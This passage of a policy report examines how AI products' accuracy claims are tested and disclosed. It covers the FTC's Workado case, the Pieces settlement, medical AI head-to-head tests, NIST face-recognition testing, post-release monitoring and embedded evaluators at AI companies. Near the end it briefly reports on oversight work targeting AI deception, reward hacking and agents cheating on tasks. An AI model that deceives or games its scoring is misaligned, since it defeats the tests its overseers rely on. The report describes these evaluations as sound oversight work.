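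The students also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best overall accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of AI-written texts. In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC gave 53% as the "accuracy rate", but the complaint shows that this figure is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it recognised. If both figures came from one test in which half the texts were human-written, the model correctly classified about 96% of the human ones. For someone checking whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy, the result would be little better than a coin toss, as the FTC argued in its complaint. But a student afraid of a false accusation would have much less to fear than "53% accurate" suggests. The announcement also credited the 53% to "independent testing", although the model's own developers had run the tests.

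Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. No court ruled on whether the 98% claim was deceptive, but the evidence for the allegation is strong because the complaint relies on results that the model's developers had published online.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids Workado from advertising how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. It also requires the company to keep records of its tests, including the sources of the data, the share of the data in each class, any steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and the reasons the data suit the product's expected use. These records would contain most of the ten items in the table, but Workado does not have to publish them.

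The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this requirement, though one clause still mentions it by name. The FTC also declined an advocacy group's request to make Workado publish how well its detectors work, saying that the order already dealt with the group's concerns.

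### Pieces and the rate of severe hallucinations

A case in Texas is harder to judge. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement and said that an investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate".

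Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The settlement is voluntary and involves no payment. In it, Pieces denies breaking the law (Troutman Pepper, 2024). Calling the rate "likely inaccurate" is weaker than finding it false, and does not establish the true rate.

A buyer could have doubted the claim without any investigation. As quoted, "<1 per 100,000" has no unit. It could mean that up to one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, or up to one sentence in 100,000, which would be about one in 3,300 summaries of 30 sentences each. Pieces would also have had to check about 300,000 items and find no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. Tortus AI's reviewers found 84 major hallucinations in 12,999 note sentences, or about 650 per 100,000. They tested different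 software and may have defined "major" more broadly, so this does not disprove the claim, but a rate so much lower needed strong evidence.

The remedy resembles part of the minimum disclosure. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that Pieces must either define any such metric and explain how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor. The agreement binds only Pieces and lasts five years.

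### Objections to a disclosure rule

The burden on companies is a stated reason for both the EU's postponement and the proposed US repeal. For most of the ten items that burden should be small, since a vendor that has run a proper test already knows the software version, threshold, exclusions and scoring rule. But subgroup results can be expensive. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points, a vendor needs roughly 140 true cases in each subgroup. If 4% of patients have the condition, that means about 3,500 consecutive scans per subgroup, with an expert reading for each. Field results cost even more, because somebody has to look for missed cases among the scans the software didn't flag. A sensible rule could let small vendors write "not tested" for a subgroup, which would still be useful to a hospital that treats many such patients.

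Trade secrets are a weaker objection. None of the ten items reveals source code, model weights or training data, and vendors can describe test data without releasing them. Keeping the data private also prevents models from memorising the answers. Vendors seem to fear unflattering comparisons. Companies in the American eye-screening study asked for anonymity, and two of the three in the Stockholm bleed study did not agree to be named. Their commercial worry is understandable, but buyers need these comparisons.

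Another objection is that nobody will read the disclosures. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC made a similar argument for dropping model cards, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. But the office proposed the repeal less than two years after publishing the rule, which left little time to measure any benefit, and the lack of demonstrated utility doesn't show that there is none.

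The cases suggest that vendors disclose what regulators require and little else. The clearance summaries for all five bleed detectors gave confidence intervals, and four gave the share of scans with a bleed, but none reported how large the bleeds were. It is also doubtful whether anyone acts on these disclosures. OpenAI warned users against relying on Whisper in high-risk settings, but medical centres still used tools based on it.

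Workado's case shows both a weakness and a benefit of disclosure. The students had in effect published a good model card, with separate results for academic and non-academic text. Workado used only the best result, and its customers apparently did not check the published figures. The FTC did, and built its case on them. A disclosure can therefore protect buyers who never read it, provided that a regulator, journalist or competitor does.

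The most serious problem is that vendors would adapt their tests to the form. A vendor could try its software at five hospitals and report only the best result, or put bedside X-rays in the same category as easier ones so that the weak result is averaged with better ones. A regulator could make this harder by fixing the categories in advance and requiring vendors to list every test they ran on the released version. The regulator would still depend on vendors to list them all, much as Ontario depended on vendors' signed statements that nobody had edited the notes.

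## Who could audit, and on what terms

Outside auditors do not have to trust a vendor's list of its own tests, because they can run the tests themselves. But they still need the software, data with known answers, and money, and whoever supplies these can set conditions. Four existing arrangements divide control differently:

| Arrangement | Who picks the data | Who pays | Who may publish | Names public? | How often |
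|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head test for a health service (London eye screening) | Researchers | Health service and a charity | Researchers | Yes, as a condition of entry | One round, on images from 2021–22 |
| Standing government test (face recognition) | NIST | NIST | NIST | Yes | Continuously |
| Monitoring after release | Nobody, since it uses whatever comes in | Vendor or buyer | Vendor or buyer | Only if they publish | Continuously or at intervals |
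| Evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators, within the access they get | Evaluators, with free computing from the company | Evaluators, after the company's redactions | Yes | Mostly pilots so far |

### Head-to-head tests for a health service

*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, the commentary by Cleland and colleagues, proposes the following steps:

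1. Define the task, the patients and the setting.
2. Find every approved product intended for that use, so that the testers do not pick favourites. Regulators could help with searchable databases.
3. Assemble accurately labelled data that no vendor has used in development. The data should be typical of the programme's patients but include enough of the most dangerous cases, in every important group of patients.
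4. Fix the required sensitivity and specificity in advance, and register the study as researchers do with clinical trials.
5. Invite every eligible company, admit only those that agree to be named, and publish the list of companies invited and their replies.
6. Run the test and publish the results under the vendors' names.
7. Repeat it as new products and versions appear.

Four of the nine authors also worked on the London eye-screening study, so they are partly recommending their own method.

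Dangerous cases are rare, so a typical set of patients has to be very large to include enough of them. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) explains how the London team chose its sample size. If software catches 96% of 100 proliferative cases, the 95% confidence interval is 90.0%–98.9%. With 300 cases, it narrows to 93.1%–97.9%. The team expected 100,000 visits to include only 100 to 150 proliferative cases among Black patients, so it set a target of 200,000 visits.

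The researchers also had to run eight companies' software on these photographs without showing the companies the photographs or the human grades. They used a secured server at the hospital trust that runs the screening programme. Each company received images from 1,000 older visits, without grades, and used them to prepare an offline version of its software. The researchers installed this version on the server, ran it on the same 1,000 visits and compared the output with the company's own. If the two matched, they ran the software on the test photographs. Hospital staff had exported the human grades to a separate location, and the researchers later matched them to the software's output using coded patient numbers.

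On a sealed server, vendors couldn't rerun a difficult case or edit their software's output, as they could have in Ontario's test of AI scribes. But sealing the server wouldn't ensure that the software a vendor submits is the version it sells. A buyer would need to check that separately, for instance by comparing the two versions' output on the same images.

The arrangement was slow. Going from invitation to verified installation took between 96 and 460 days, depending on the vendor. One product needed 105 days to process the images, although the researchers cut this to 15 by running several copies at once. They had published a paper describing the completed run by August 2024, but the accuracy results came out only in late 2025. By then, some vendors may have been selling newer versions. Fajtl and colleagues think a cloud-based environment and a standard way of connecting the software would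 have avoided many of the delays. A second round should also be quicker because the researchers have worked out the procedure.

Vendors could also decline. The team sent its first 22 invitations in May 2022, and 18 vendors expressed interest, but only five had confirmed by December, and three more joined later. Some of those that withdrew could not make their software work offline or deliver it within six months, so a refusal does not necessarily mean a product is bad. Publishing the list of refusals, as Cleland and colleagues propose, would put some pressure on vendors to take part, but buyers would still not know how the missing products perform.

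### NIST's tests of face recognition

A standing test doesn't have to be set up again for each study. NIST has tested face recognition since 2000 and has accepted new software continuously since 2017. Developers send it compiled programs. NIST runs these on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see, including mugshots and visa application photos. It charges developers nothing and publishes the results under their names.

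In 2018 NIST reported that the best face recognition software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of about 12 million people, compared with 4% in 2014. Repeated testing showed this improvement but probably did not cause most of it. NIST attributed the gains to deep neural networks, which were improving image recognition generally at the time. It also found that accuracy still varied widely between developers, which a buyer could not have learned from the best result alone.

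The published results also make vendors' claims easier to check. In 2019 NIST reported on 189 algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched photographs of Asian and African American people 10 to 100 times as often as photographs of white people. In 2024 the FTC challenged the company IntelliVision for claiming that its face recognition software was free of gender and racial bias, and cited NIST results showing that the software's error rates varied between groups. Without a standing test, the FTC would have needed to find or commission such evidence.

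These tests largely solve the problems of anonymity, small samples and outdated results. Participation is still voluntary, and a good result on mugshots does not guarantee a good result on blurred security footage. Vendors can also quote whichever of NIST's many results suits them best, but anyone can look up the others.

Systems that generate text would be much harder to test this way. A computer can score millions of photograph comparisons because each pair either shows the same person or doesn't. A medical note can be correct in many wordings, so NIST would need either many expert readers or a language model as a judge, and the model would make errors of its own.

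A language-model test would also be harder to keep secret. Face-recognition developers hand over a program, but companies usually run their most capable language models on their own servers. The test questions would pass through those servers and could end up in the training data for the next model. An agency could write new questions for each round, but then scores might change only because the questions had become easier or harder. Alternatively, the company could install its model on a government server, but it would have to trust the agency with its most valuable property.

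Speech recognition is a better candidate for auditing. An agency could keep a secret collection of recordings with careful transcripts, run vendors' software on them offline and count word errors automatically. It would still need people to look for fabricated sentences.

### Monitoring after release

Both kinds of test use stored data, so neither can show what happens when patients, equipment or software change. NIST's March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues examines how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report collects opinions and published experience but does not measure how well any monitoring method works.

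It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether it stays available, how people use it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Counting errors belongs mainly to the first area. A major obstacle there is the lack of a reference standard, because in ordinary use correct answers may arrive late, cost too much to obtain, or never exist.

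An organisation that waits for users to report errors sees only some of them:

reported errors = actual errors × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose an AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes a month and 1,000 contain an invented detail. If doctors notice 30% of these and report a third of the ones they notice, the vendor receives 100 reports. It might conclude that 1% of notes contain an invented detail, when the true figure is 10%. If doctors start to trust the software more and notice only 15%, the number of reports will halve even though the software has not improved.

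Random checks avoid this problem. If someone compared 400 randomly chosen notes with the recordings, they would find about 40 with an invented detail and could put the true rate between roughly 7% and 13%. But random checks do not work well for rare errors. Suppose eye-screening software clears 9,500 patients, ten of whom have serious disease. A specialist who re-examines 500 of the cleared patients at random has a 58% chance of finding none of the ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the specialist would need to re-examine about 2,500.

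An organisation can also watch for changes it can detect without knowing the correct answers, such as a new type of scanner or a sudden rise in the share of cases the software flags. Researchers could tell from such a rise that the threshold on Google's breast-screening software was out of date. However, these signals can't show how many errors the software makes, because the share of flagged cases can stay the same while the software misses more true cases and flags more healthy people.

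User feedback has its own bias. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and participants thought incident monitoring relied too much on news coverage. Incident counts are a poor way to compare two products, because the one with more users or press attention could easily have more reports.

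The necessary information is often split between organisations. A hospital has the recordings and the patients' later diagnoses, while the vendor knows when it changed the software. The developer of the underlying language model may not know that a hospital is using it. Privacy law can prevent these organisations from sharing records without consent, and companies have little incentive to publish incidents that could embarrass them or lead to legal claims. Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring and a shortage of qualified staff.

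Monitoring is the best remedy for outdated results because it can follow every new version and cover far more cases than a one-off study. But it does little about anonymity unless those doing it have to publish their findings. A group of hospitals could run a continuing field audit by checking random samples using the same method and publishing the results by product and version, though someone would have to pay experts to read the samples.

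### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some evaluators now work inside the companies whose systems they assess. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a workspace.

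These evaluators mainly study the dangers of very capable models, so a hospital can't learn from their reports how often an AI scribe invents a symptom. Their agreements are still useful examples of what an outside auditor can get from a company that owns the system, the data and the building.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the main terms. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

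METR's 5 November assessment shows how much redaction can matter. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

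METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from this assessment. That is much broader than the categories announced in October. The work had begun in August, before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference.

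A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, under the same title). A confidential copy would meet the stated concern about competitors, provided the committee kept it secure.

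Audits can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR has also criticised a company it works with, finding in a review published in May (METR, 2026) that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR needs the companies' permission for access, and a less established evaluator might be more reluctant to risk losing that access.

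OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors. OpenAI's terms are tighter, because it can request redactions and delays to publication. A delay can be reasonable if a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it also makes the findings older by the time buyers read them.

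Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of these terms. For six weeks from early December, the nonprofit's staff will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The pilot comes closest to an audit of the evaluation choices behind a developer's claims. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

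Transluce will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them.

Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly is essential to the agreement.

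OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027 but has not settled the details.

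These arrangements involve only one company, so naming it is easy, but they do not prevent a company from choosing which evaluators to admit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Deep access also does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

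An outside evaluator can test a product that anyone can buy without asking the vendor's permission, and the vendor can't easily refuse. Gray Swan, which sells security services, runs a public tracker of how often named AI agents cheat on tasks, and it can test new versions as they come out. But alarming results could bring it customers. This is more of a reason to doubt the overall cheating rates than the comparison between products, unless some of the vendors are also its customers. Publishing the tasks would let others check for bias, but would also let developers train on them. Gray Swan could avoid this by showing the tasks privately to a second auditor.

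### What buyers could require

Vendors have some reasonable objections to independent tests. Cleland and colleagues acknowledge that a company with data supporting its claims takes a commercial risk by submitting to another evaluation. They reply that a good independent result would make the company's claims more credible and that a bad one could help it find what to fix. This argument will probably persuade only vendors that expect to do well.

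Audits also take a lot of work. In the London study, vendors took an average of 121 days to prepare their software, and checking the installation took another 101. A small company would not have the resources to do this separately for every hospital. Protecting trade secrets is easier. The London researchers signed confidentiality agreements when vendors asked, and could still publish accuracy results under the products' names.

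A large buyer can overcome much of the reluctance by making an independent test a condition of the contract. Conditions of this kind could deal with the main failures in the seven cases, though each has a cost:

| Failure | Possible condition | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors decline | No contract without a test on the buyer's data | Fewer vendors bid |
| Vendors stay anonymous | The buyer may publish results with the product's name and version | Vendors spend more effort tuning for the test |
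| Results are out of date | The vendor announces major updates and the buyer retests first | Improvements reach users later |
| The sample is too small | The buyer sets a minimum number of true cases in advance | Several buyers may have to pool their data |

Ontario's competition shows that a buyer can make every bidder take a test. Supply Ontario could have used that power to require a sealed test on 200 recordings instead of two, with a minimum accuracy score.

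A national screening programme has even more influence, because its contract would be worth a lot of money to any vendor. A family doctor who buys one subscription has almost none, and would have to rely on tests run by a larger buyer. Even a hospital group may be too small a customer to make the developer of a general language model hand over the model for testing. But the group can still set conditions for the company that builds a scribe on that model, such as telling the hospital when the model changes.
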